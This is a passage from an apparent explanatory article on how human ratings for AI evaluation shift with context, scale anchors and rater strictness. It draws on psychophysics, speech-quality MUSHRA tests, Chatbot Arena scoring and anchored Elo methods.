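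The psychologist Warren Torgerson extended the method to boundaries that vary from one judgment to the next. In his version, an answer that raters accept 84% of the time lies one standard deviation above the average boundary, but this standard deviation combines variation in raters' impressions with variation in the boundary.

### Quality and strictness in a single verdict

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineers in the 1950s, deals with the simplest category rating, a yes or a no. This rating has only one boundary, called the criterion, and the theory separates where the rater places it from how well the rater can tell good from bad.

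Suppose impressions of good answers average 2, impressions of bad answers average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A lenient rater accepts anything above 0.5, and a strict rater accepts anything above 1.5.

| | Accepts good answers | Accepts bad answers | Picks the good answer from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 93% | 31% | 92% |
| Strict rater | 69% | 7% | 92% |

The two raters are equally perceptive. For each of them, the z values of the two acceptance rates differ by 2, the distance between good and bad answers (1.5 and −0.5 for the lenient rater, 0.5 and −1.5 for the strict one). A researcher who already knows which answers are good can therefore measure a rater's perceptiveness and strictness separately. This is impossible with a new answer, because an acceptance rate of 84% could come from the lenient rater judging an answer of quality 1.5 or the strict rater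 judging a much better one of quality 2.5.

When raters choose between two answers, the criterion doesn't affect their choice, just as a judge's leniency doesn't affect Thurstone's comparisons. Some bias can remain, such as a habit of choosing the first answer, but a developer can balance that by reversing the order for half of the raters.

If raters apply the standard that users would apply, their criterion is the acceptance threshold a developer needs when deciding what to release, and comparisons can't reveal it. But the criterion also moves for reasons unrelated to users. Stewart, Brown and Chater's *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) describes a 1980 experiment in which Purks, Callahan, Braida and Durlach grouped people's judgments of each stimulus by the stimulus that came just before it. The previous stimulus didn't affect how well people could tell the stimuli apart,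 but it shifted the boundaries between the categories.

### How the other answers move the boundaries

The best-known account of how context changes ratings is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed from the 1960s on. It treats a rating as a compromise between two tendencies. Raters try to give each category an equal share of the range from the worst item to the best, and they also try to use each category equally often. For a five-point scale the formula is

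rating = 1 + 4 × (w × R + (1 − w) × F)

R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance above the worst item divided by the distance from worst to best. F is its position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The weight w sets the balance between the two.

Take an answer worth 5 on some underlying scale of quality, and give the two tendencies equal weight:

| Values of the answers in the batch | R | F | Rating of the answer worth 5 |
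|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The first two batches have the same best and worst answers, but the rating of the answer worth 5 changes by a full point because it ranks second from the bottom in the first batch and second from the top in the second. A developer who released everything rated 3 or higher would withhold it in the first case and release it in the second. In the third batch, a mediocre answer replaces the worst one. The answer worth 5 still ranks second from the bottom, but its rating falls to 1.9 because it is now close to the lower end of the range.

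Parducci found that the theory held for the heaviness of weights, the size of squares, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied it to a task closer to rating chatbots, in which people judged the overall performance of imaginary students from one or two exam scores. Using a scale this way is sensible if the aim is to distinguish the items in a batch, since giving five answers a 4 doesn't show which is better. It is much less helpful if the developer wants to know whether the whole batch is any good.

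In Harry Helson's older, simpler adaptation-level theory, people judge each item against a neutral point, a kind of average of what they have experienced, so the same item seems better after a run of bad ones. An answer worth 5 is below the first batch's average of 5.8 but above the second's average of 4, so both theories predict a higher rating in the second batch. Their predictions differ for batches with the same average but different ranges. If only the average matters, an answer worth 4 should get the same rating among 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 as among 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but range-frequency theory predicts 2.25 in the wider batch and 2 in the narrower one. Helson's average also includes experience from before the experiment, so a rater who uses an excellent chatbot every day may be harsh from the first answer.

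Ratings also depend on the order of the items. In experiments where people label tones or lines by size, each response tends to be too close to the previous item (assimilation) and slightly too far from items two or more places back (contrast). Stewart and colleagues knew of no such experiment without strong order effects, except where people made no mistakes. Most of these experiments tell people the correct label after each response. Without that feedback, people's own previous responses influence them more, and their responses shift toward earlier items as well as the most recent one. Raters of AI outputs seldom get feedback, so a run of generous ratings may make the next ones more generous. Showing each rater the answers in a different random order keeps order effects from favoring particular answers on average, but it doesn't correct any individual rating.

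### How many levels can people identify?

People can tell hundreds of pairs of tones apart, but if an experimenter numbers the tones, plays one at a time and asks them to identify it, they make mistakes once there are more than about five tones. The psychologist George Miller drew attention to this puzzling limit in 1956. The task is called absolute identification.

Researchers measure performance in bits. Identifying two equally likely items without error conveys 1 bit, four items convey 2 bits and eight convey 3. Stewart and colleagues collected published limits, including these:

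| What varies | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels identified perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Pitch | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 8.6 |

The highest figure in the collection is 4.5 bits, or about 23 levels, for the slope of a line. Most are far lower, and spacing the items further apart hardly helps. In one experiment on pitch, the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz in the narrowest set and from 363 to 652 in the widest, and people did almost equally well with both. Practice usually helps only a little.

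Adding more labels doesn't help either. Stewart and colleagues had 120 students identify six, eight or ten tones. The students' responses carried 1.26 bits of information about the tone for all three sets when the tones were 6% apart in frequency, and between 1.39 and 1.52 bits when they were 12% apart. That is about as much information as they would give by perfectly identifying only two or three tones.

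A ten-point scale for chatbot answers may therefore carry little more information per rating than a five-point one. The comparison is loose, because the tones differed in only one respect, while answers differ in accuracy, clarity, style and much else, which gives raters more information to use. Averaging many raters' scores can also reveal differences too small for any one rater to report reliably. Judging whether an answer is acceptable takes only two levels, which is well within the limit, but raters may not be able to keep the boundary between those levels in the same place.

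### Is any judgment absolute?

Some psychologists think raters have no fixed boundaries between ratings. Donald Laming argued in 1984 that people compare each item only with the one before it, and that they can distinguish just five relations: much less, less, equal, more and much more. A judgment with five possible outcomes can convey at most 2.3 bits of information, which is close to the limit for judgments of loudness and pitch.

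Stewart and colleagues turned this idea into a detailed model. In it, the listener notices the difference between the current tone and the previous one, converts it into a number of steps, and adds it to the correct label for the previous tone. If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems two steps higher, the listener answers 6 without needing to remember what a 6 sounds like.

In the model, assimilation and contrast occur because traces of earlier differences mix into the current one. Suppose the tones are 2, then 8, then 5. The first jump is 6 steps up and the second is 3 steps down. If a tenth of the first jump mixes into the second, the listener perceives a drop of 2.4 steps and responds with 5.6, rounded to a label. The response has moved toward the previous tone, 8, and away from the one before that, 2.

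An experiment with tones and hisses supports this account over the idea that sequence effects merely bias an absolute judgment. Stewart and Chater asked people to identify eight loudnesses, each of which could be a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced the response less, and people became less accurate. If the influence were a bias, reducing it should have made them more accurate. One would expect the drop in accuracy if people needed the previous sound for comparison and found it harder to compare with a different kind of sound.

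Experiments in which people sort items into only two categories are especially relevant to judgments of acceptability. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater reported that the order of items strongly affects such judgments. Stewart and Brown later had people sort tones into low and high, which should have been easy for anyone who could remember the boundary between them. People were accurate only when the previous tone determined the answer, for example when a tone was lower than one they had just learned was low. In *Psychophysical scaling* (1992), Gregory Lockhead went further and argued that people compare whole objects before they judge any one attribute. He noted that the judged loudness of a tone depends on how much it differs from the previous tone in pitch as well as in loudness.

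Evidence that memory for loudness lasts overnight counts against the strong claim. Lawrence Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of an entire set of tones from one day to the next. People's judgments on each day leaned toward the labels that had applied the day before, even when their task was to judge ratios between successive tones. They must have remembered something about the absolute loudness for at least a day. Stewart and colleagues concede that their claim "may well be too strong", and that long-term memories of magnitude may exist but be too fuzzy to support these judgments, or for some reason go unused.

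Later exchanges narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Scott Brown, Tony Marley and Yves Lacouture reported in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that people were more accurate after a large jump, and objected that the relative model could predict this only by getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the gain when fitted to individual trials instead of averages, but underestimates it.

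Unevenly spaced items pose a different problem. If tones 1 and 2 are far apart and tones 2 and 3 are close together, a listener has to know where the gaps are to convert a difference into a number of steps. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that this takes long-term knowledge but argue that it can be knowledge of the differences between items. Their critics call this knowledge long-term memory for the set.

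In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the theories more directly by giving people the tasks that each theory says they perform. In the first experiment, students identified eight lines by length, each 16% longer than the last. They also matched a line in the center of the screen to one of eight lines around it, which resembles comparing an item with a set of memories. In both tasks they did best with the shortest and longest lines and made similar errors. In the second experiment, people had to report how many steps longer or shorter each line was than the one before. They did this badly, and their mistakes followed a different pattern from those in ordinary identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each item with remembered examples. The experiment doesn't rule out relative judgment, since people might use differences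 they can't easily report, but it makes relative judgment look less like the natural way to do the task. Guest and colleagues also reviewed the literature and found slightly more evidence for some form of absolute memory than against it.

A rater can judge a chatbot answer on its own when there is something outside the set of answers to check it against. For example, a rater who knows that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 can reject 1658 without having seen any other answer. A listener numbering tones has no such check, because nothing about a tone in the middle of a set marks it as number 5, and can rely only on memory and the other tones. Chatbot ratings are more likely to be relative when they also lack an outside check, as when a rater decides whether a summary is clear enough or a joke is funny enough.

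### Opinion scores for synthetic speech

The best evidence on these effects in AI evaluation comes from tests of synthetic speech. Developers play recordings to listeners, who rate them one at a time from 1 to 5, and publish the average as a mean opinion score. The method is called "absolute category rating", but Lechler and Balić write that such ratings "are not truly absolute".

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much the scores depend on what else listeners hear. They started with existing ratings of 187 sources of speech, most of them synthesizers and voice converters from more than a decade of research. Then they ran separate new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources, and nobody took part in more than one of these tests.

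The scores of some systems fell by about a point. The largest fall was 1.28 points, for a 2011 synthesizer that came last among the top 11. In the original test, no listener gave any of the top 11 a rating of 1, but in the new test listeners gave many 1s. This is range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale however good or bad the recordings are. Range-frequency theory predicts this effect when the worst items are removed.

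The new tests had different listeners from the original as well as a narrower range, so comparing the new tests with each other is more informative. The same synthesizer scored 0.89 points below its original score when listeners heard the top 23, and another 0.39 lower when they heard only the top 11. But the largest falls didn't grow steadily as the tests narrowed, and they exceeded a point even with the top 93.

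Listeners only partly spread their ratings to fill the scale. Even in tests with the narrowest range of quality, where they heard nothing bad, they chose high ratings more often than low ones. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that people keep some sense of absolute quality, which fits the evidence that they retain some memory of magnitude from day to day.

A narrow range also makes small differences easier to detect. The original test showed reliable differences in only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11, while the new test showed them in 25. When raters spread similar recordings over the whole scale, their scores reveal finer differences but are a poorer guide to absolute quality.

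Progress in the field can narrow the range without anyone intending it. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study that rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order, but their scores fell by a full point. Published scores for Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesizer, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to better competition. Because scores can shift this much between tests, comparing a new system's 4.2 with an old system's 4.5 from an earlier test would be misleading.

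Lechler and Balić found the opposite problem at the top of the scale. They tested four high-quality codecs, which compress speech for transmission. Ordinary five-point ratings couldn't separate codecs adjacent in quality, but tests that also played a clean reference and a degraded recording separated some of them. Each five-point session included one poor recording and one clean one to check listeners' attention. These two recordings may have kept the range wide and left the good codecs crowded near the top.

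The problem also affects software that predicts opinion scores, which is trained on human ratings much as a reward model is. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) points out that a predictor may underestimate high-quality speech if its designers ignore range-equalizing bias. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a competition in which teams had to predict scores from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests. Several teams beat the baseline system, but a retrospective, *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), reports that they fell well short of the original human ratings.

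Guidelines now tell reviewers not to compare mean opinion scores between papers or between separate listening tests. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to include rival systems in their own test instead of quoting the rivals' published scores. Researchers still use the five-point scale. In *AudioCALM* (2026), listeners rated the output of a model that generates speech, music and other sounds from 1 to 5, after hearing labeled examples of a 1, a 3 and a 5.

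### Ratings of chatbot answers

There is less evidence on ratings of written answers. The most detailed ratings come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". It took 15 answers to each of 50 requests and collected 25 ratings from 1 to 5 for each of the 750 answers. It also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers.

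Raters often disagreed about how good an answer was. Ratings alone can't show whether they had different impressions of the answer or set different boundaries between ratings. But people also disagreed widely when comparing answers, where strictness cancels out, so at least part of the disagreement must come from taste or inconsistency.

Jiang and colleagues also checked how well reward models and language-model judges matched the average human rating. The match was worse for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. Some of this is statistically expected. A correlation usually falls when the items are more alike, even if the errors stay the same size, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are more spread out. The result is a reason not to rely on small differences in score, but it doesn't show that the models are worse at judging these answers.

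The study didn't vary which other answers a rater saw, so it can't show how much context affected the ratings. A developer could find out by giving two groups of raters the same answers, mixed with poor answers for one group and excellent answers for the other. If the boundary of acceptability is stable, both groups should accept the same share of the shared answers.

Moving boundaries could also distort graded comparisons, in which raters choose labels such as "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that the developers of the language model Llama 3 collected four such grades, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. They propose using every grade by scoring a preference for the first answer as 1, a tie as 0.5, a preference for the second answer as 0, and other grades in between. Their theory assumes that the average of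 these numbers equals the share of people who prefer the first answer, whatever set of labels raters use.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. If 60% of raters call it better and 40% call the two answers the same, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as the theory requires. Now suppose raters have just seen many pairs with enormous differences, so 60% call this pair the same and only 40% call the first answer better. The average falls to 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85, although neither answer has changed.

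Liu and colleagues suggest defining the labels for raters, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer the answer. This gives the label a meaning that doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch, if raters can guess what other people would prefer. Defining the labels this way would help fix the scale's unit, but not its zero point.

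## Do fixed reference examples make judgments comparable?

Ratings shift from one batch to the next partly because listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever range of quality they hear, as Cooper and Yamagishi found. One remedy is to put the same items, called anchors, in every batch, so that raters always have something constant to judge against. Anchors can make ratings more consistent across batches, but they show whether an answer is acceptable only if someone has already established how acceptable the anchors are.

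Psychologists also use the word "anchoring" for a bias. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number they saw, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65.

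A reference item gives raters information they need, unlike the irrelevant number on the wheel. A sample answer marked 3 out of 5, for example, shows a rater what a 3 means. But if the screen also shows that a reward model gave the new answer a 4, that number may pull the rater's own score toward 4, much as the wheel did. A developer who wants independent judgments should therefore show the sample and hide the reward model's score.

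### A hidden reference and degraded copies

Audio engineers have the most experience with anchors. Many use a listening test called MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The International Telecommunication Union publishes the standard version, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which recommends recordings of about 10 seconds. The listener can play the original, labeled as the reference, and up to 12 unlabeled versions of it. One unlabeled version is identical to the original. Two others, the anchors, are copies with the frequencies removed above 3.5 kilohertz (roughly the range of an old telephone line) and above 7 kilohertz. The rest come from the systems under test. The listener switches freely between versions and scores each from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal parts that run from "bad"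 to "excellent".

The hidden items also help identify careless listeners. The standard excludes anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the test items, or who scores the 7-kilohertz copy above 90 on more than 15% of them.

Listeners can be very consistent within a single test. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil. One test included the same Hindi synthesizer twice, and listeners gave the two copies average scores of 68.99 and 68.47.

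MUSHRA assumes that nothing can sound better than the original. This is reasonable for compressed music, because compression can only lose information, but a speech synthesizer may read a sentence better than the person who recorded it. Varadhan and colleagues tested the assumption by having 15 listeners per language compare a synthesizer with a human recording without knowing which was which. The listeners scored the synthesizer from −3 (much worse than the human) to 3 (much better). The best Tamil synthesizer averaged 0.24, slightly better than the human, and the best Hindi one averaged −0.10.

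The MUSHRA scores gave a very different impression. The researchers then ran the test again with new listeners and no labeled reference, though the human recording was still among the unlabeled versions:

| Test | Best synthesizer | Human recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, labeled reference | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, no labeled reference | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |
| Tamil, labeled reference | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
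| Tamil, no labeled reference | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |

Varadhan and colleagues think listeners were scoring how closely each version matched the reference instead of how good it sounded. A listener who can play the reference can also recognize its hidden copy and give it a high score for that reason alone. Without the label, the same human recordings fell from "excellent" to "good".

The rule for excluding listeners makes this worse by removing people who hear faults in the human recording. When the researchers applied the rule more strictly, the synthesizers' scores fell and the human recording's score rose, though the ranking stayed the same. Similarly, raters who see a doctor's written answer labeled as the reference may mark down a chatbot's answer that is equally good but organized differently.

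Using degraded copies as anchors assumes that their quality is roughly the same in every test. In Varadhan and colleagues' Hindi test, however, the 3.5-kilohertz copy scored 70.8, higher than all three synthesizers. The filter had muffled the voice but left its human rhythm and intonation intact. For Tamil, the researchers made an anchor by spoiling a synthesizer's output with flat pitch, slow speech, mispronunciations and skipped words. It scored 20.1, yet the best synthesizer still scored well below the human recording. They concluded that such tests may not need low anchors. But the two anchors were in different languages, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of changing the anchor alone.

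*How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, a study of expert listeners and anchors, found that when the quality of the anchor changed, listeners shifted their scale by up to 60% of the change. An anchor that is 5 points better in one test than in another could therefore move the other ratings by up to 3 points, which may be more than the difference between two good systems.

Keeping the anchors constant doesn't make ratings comparable, because the other items still affect them. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) found discrepancies of up to 22% between the results of MUSHRA listening tests, which they attributed to the range and spacing of the items. Balyka and Zielinski later gave more than 120 listeners sets of recordings that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that the spacing of the items distorted the scale more than the verbal labels did.

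This makes it risky to use an anchor to convert scores from one test to another. Suppose an anchor scores 30 in one test and 40 in the next. Subtracting 10 from every score in the second test would align the anchors, but if the scale has stretched unevenly, a recording near the top may need a different correction. The ITU standard says not to use additional anchors to rescale results between tests. In a review of such biases, Zielinski called assessment methods "inherently relative" and warned researchers not to read a score as "good" or "excellent" just because it falls next to that label on the scale.

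### Does "strongest imaginable" mean the same thing to everyone?

Words can also serve as anchors. In 1993 Barry Green and colleagues introduced the labeled magnitude scale, a line with verbal labels on which people mark the strength of a taste or another sensation. They positioned each label using the numbers people gave it in magnitude estimation, the method that Stevens championed. The labels are unevenly spaced, with "moderate" about a sixth of the way up the line, "strong" about a third, and "strongest imaginable" at the top.

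Two people's marks are comparable only if "strongest imaginable" means the same strength to both. Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studies taste, argued that it often doesn't. Some people, whom Bartoshuk called supertasters, experience certain bitter compounds much more intensely than others, and the strongest taste they can imagine is probably more intense too.

Suppose two people rate a drink's bitterness by marking a line whose top stands for the strongest taste they can imagine. That taste has an intensity of 100 for an ordinary taster and 200 for a supertaster. The drink's bitterness has an intensity of 40 for the ordinary taster, who marks the line 40% of the way up, and 60 for the supertaster, who marks it 30% of the way up. The supertaster's mark is lower even though the drink tastes 50% more bitter to them.

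To fix this, Bartoshuk changed the top label to the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. For many people this is a pain or a blinding light, which should have little to do with how they taste bitterness. The comparison still depends on the groups having similar extremes, so it could fail if one group has known much worse pain than the other. Bartoshuk also had people rate the loudness of tones as well as tastes. If hearing is unrelated to taste, the tones provide a common standard for comparing the two groups.

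A scale for chatbot answers that ends in "best answer imaginable" would have the same weakness. A doctor can probably imagine a much better answer to a medical question than a patient can. Even if the two thought equally well of an answer, the doctor would give it a lower score.

### Correcting each rater with shared examples

Researchers can measure how each rater uses a scale by having everyone rate the same examples. Gary King and colleagues developed this method for surveys and published it in 2004. People first rate their own situation and then rate several anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, systematic differences in the vignette ratings should come from how people use the scale.

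In one example, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, even though Mexico held competitive elections and China didn't. One vignette described a man who couldn't vote, thought nobody in government cared about his problem and suffered in silence. Around 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his.

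The simplest correction replaces each rating with its position among the rater's own ratings of the vignettes. Here is how it might work with chatbot answers, using two reference answers in place of vignettes:

| | Borderline reference | Good reference | New answer | Position of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the references |
| Lenient rater | 4 | 5 | 4 | Level with the borderline reference |

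The lenient rater gave the new answer a 4 and the strict rater gave it a 3, but after the correction, the strict rater's judgment is the higher one relative to the references. With two references, an answer can fall in five positions (below both, level with either one, between them, or above both), and the method doesn't require the steps of the scale to be equal.

The correction assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for whatever else they rate, and that they all understand each vignette to describe the same level. In 2011 Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions with older people in England who had rated their physical and mental abilities. Both failed, although a weaker test did not reject consistent scale use for mental abilities.

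It is safer to assume that raters use the scale consistently when they judge chatbot answers than when they judge themselves, because the references and the new answer are the same kind of thing. People may rate themselves more generously or more modestly than they rate a stranger. Assuming that raters see the references alike is less safe. If one rater notices a factual error in the good reference and another misses it, placing a new answer above or below that reference means something different for each of them. And if a rater scores the borderline reference above the good one, the method can't assign a single position to an answer scored between them.

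### An arbitrary anchor and a meaningful one

A corrected rating shows only where an answer stands relative to the references, so its usefulness depends on what is known about them. Chatbot Arena once used an anchor chosen only to keep its numbers stable. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, explains in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* that adding the same number to every model's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. It therefore fixed the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 each time it calculated the leaderboard.

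On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model that scores 1514, 400 points above Mixtral, should therefore beat Mixtral in 10 out of 11 decisive votes. A score of 1514 from another month would mean the same if users sent similar requests and judged the answers in a similar way. But the score doesn't show whether users found either model's answers adequate.

Comparing scores without a shared anchor can be badly misleading. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the software behind the leaderboard, included a sample calculation that fixed no model's score. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1124, which would suggest the model was almost equal to Mixtral, at 1114. On LMArena's leaderboard for hard prompts, the same Gemini model scored 1462. Because the two Gemini scores had no shared anchor and came from different votes, the 338-point difference between them does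 not measure a gain in quality.

OpenAI used a more meaningful anchor for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and they also wrote demonstrations, which were example answers meant to show what a good answer looked like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the reward model's scores had no natural level, so the researchers shifted them to give the demonstrations an average score of 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model scored an answer above the average demonstration, which doesn't necessarily mean the answer is better than what a person would write.

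For a single request, the sign of the adjusted score doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer is better or worse than the person's demonstration. The researchers subtracted one number from every score, but comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each request. Suppose the demonstrations for two requests score 4 and 0 before the adjustment, and the chatbot's answers score 3 and 1. The demonstrations average 2, so the researchers subtract 2 from every score. The chatbot's first answer now scores 1, which is positive even though the answer is worse than the demonstration. Its second answer scores −1, which is negative even though the answer is better than the demonstration.

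This didn't affect training, where such constants cancel. A developer could make zero meaningful for each request by subtracting the score of that request's own demonstration. Zero would then mean that an answer is as good as the one a particular labeler wrote. It still wouldn't mark the border of acceptability, because that labeler may have written a poor answer or one much better than users need.

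OpenAI's labelers did make judgments closer to that border. When they evaluated the finished models, they rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant or failed to follow the instruction. The researchers used these judgments to compare models but not to set the reward model's zero point.

### Using ratings to anchor comparisons

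The most thorough attempt to combine the two kinds of judgment is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which had experts both rate and compare the same paintings. This makes it possible to see what each method contributes. The study used 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. A separate panel of five experts judged each group on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

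They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each of these qualities, giving 3,750 ratings. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from the same group and chose a winner or called a tie. Each panel compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on all five qualities, for 45,900 judgments in all.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Part of this difference might arise because hundreds of comparisons give a finer ranking than a five-point scale, which forces many of the 50 paintings to tie. But when the researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612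 pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of the pairs, against 42.4% for direct comparisons. They also report that comparisons kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of judgments. However, the experts knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, which may have helped. The comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours in total against about 7 for the ratings.

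Before they began, the experts each studied reference paintings that illustrated the five score levels, and they could look at them again at any time. Individual experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because the panels judged different paintings. But it suggests that reference examples alone don't make people use a scale in the same way.

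Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and the level from the ratings. For each group of paintings and each quality, they looked for paintings rated around 2, 3 and 4, and picked up to two at each level on which the experts agreed most. These became the anchors. The fitting then proceeded as follows:

1. Every painting starts with the same score under Elo, the chess rating system. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for surprising results.
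2. After each pass through all the comparisons, every anchor moves 15% of the way back toward a target score set by its rating. An anchor that has drifted 100 points above its target drops by 15.
3. After 150 passes, an S-shaped curve converts each painting's score, q, to the five-point scale:

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

The constants a and b are the same for all groups and qualities, and the researchers chose them to fit the anchors' ratings.

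As a check, they also fitted the comparisons with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, adding a penalty for moving the anchors away from their ratings. The final scores from the two methods differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale. The anchors helped to set the level of the scores, since the average difference was 0.282 points without them in the fitting. The comparisons had already determined the order of the paintings, and the two methods agreed on it slightly better without the anchors (rank correlation 0.9993) than with them (0.9951).

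The figure of 0.157 measures the difference between the two methods' scores, not the error in either. Both methods use the same anchors, so if the experts had rated every anchor a point too high, both sets of scores would tend to be too high and might still agree. Zhao and colleagues say that the anchors define a scale on which these experts agree, not a universal scale of beauty. No expert judged more than one group, so a landscape and a figure painting that both score 3 are equally good only if the two panels meant the same thing by a 3. A developer would face the same question when comparing legal and medical answers rated by separate panels.

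The researchers also used an AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in place of the experts to score new images with less effort. The model compared 50 reference images with one another, then compared each of about 2,950 others with 10 of those references. This took 30,725 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would have taken about 4.5 million. With 5 references per image instead of 10, a model trained on the resulting scores ranked the experts' paintings almost as well. But the linear correlation between its scores and the expert-agreed ones fell from 0.695 to 0.565, so the spacing of the scores suffered more than their order.

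This method places images more efficiently, but its scale has no fixed level. The formula stretches the scores so that the worst image in the collection always gets about 1.2 and the best about 4.8. Even if every image were terrible, the best would still get about 4.8. Avoiding this requires references whose quality level someone has established independently of the collection.

### Placing a new answer next to borderline ones

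Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit. A panel has already judged three older answers to this question one at a time, and 20%, 50% and 95% of the panel accepted them. Other raters now compare a new answer with each of the three, without seeing these percentages. The Bradley–Terry model turns the new answer's share of wins into a lead, which is the logarithm of its odds of winning:

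| Reference answer | Accepted by | New answer wins | New answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Borderline | 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Good | 95% | 30% | −0.85 |

If the borderline reference is set to zero, the new answer scores 1.10 and the good reference scores 1.95. With 60 independent comparisons against the borderline reference, the new answer's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7. The developer could be fairly confident that the new answer is better than one that half of the panel accepted.

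The developer can use the other references to estimate what share of people would accept the new answer, which the 75% does not measure. The log odds of acceptance are 0 for the borderline reference and 2.94 for the good one. The new answer lies 56% of the way from the borderline reference to the good one, so if the log odds rise steadily between them, they are about 1.66 for the new answer, and about 84% of the panel would accept it. The developer could release the answer if the requirement is 80% acceptance, subject to the margin of error, but not if it is 95%.

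A single reference would be riskier because a large lead over it doesn't always mean a large gain in acceptability. If the new answer were just the borderline reference with a spelling mistake corrected, it might win 95% of comparisons with the original, for a score of 2.94, although hardly anyone who rejected the original would accept the corrected version. That score would put it above the good reference, but the good reference would easily win a direct comparison. A developer who used both references would see this contradiction.

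The references can also be borderline for different reasons. The ITU standard advises that audio anchors should have faults similar to those of the systems being tested, and the same advice makes sense here. One reference might be accurate but vague, and another clear but missing an exception in the law. If a new answer beats the vague one 90% of the time and the incomplete one only 40% of the time, its position depends on the fault in the reference, and one number can't represent it. The developer would then do better to ask raters directly whether they would accept the answer. Asking directly is also better when a request is new, because no one has yet judged any answers to it that could serve as references.

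## Does a rater's standard of acceptability stay the same over time?

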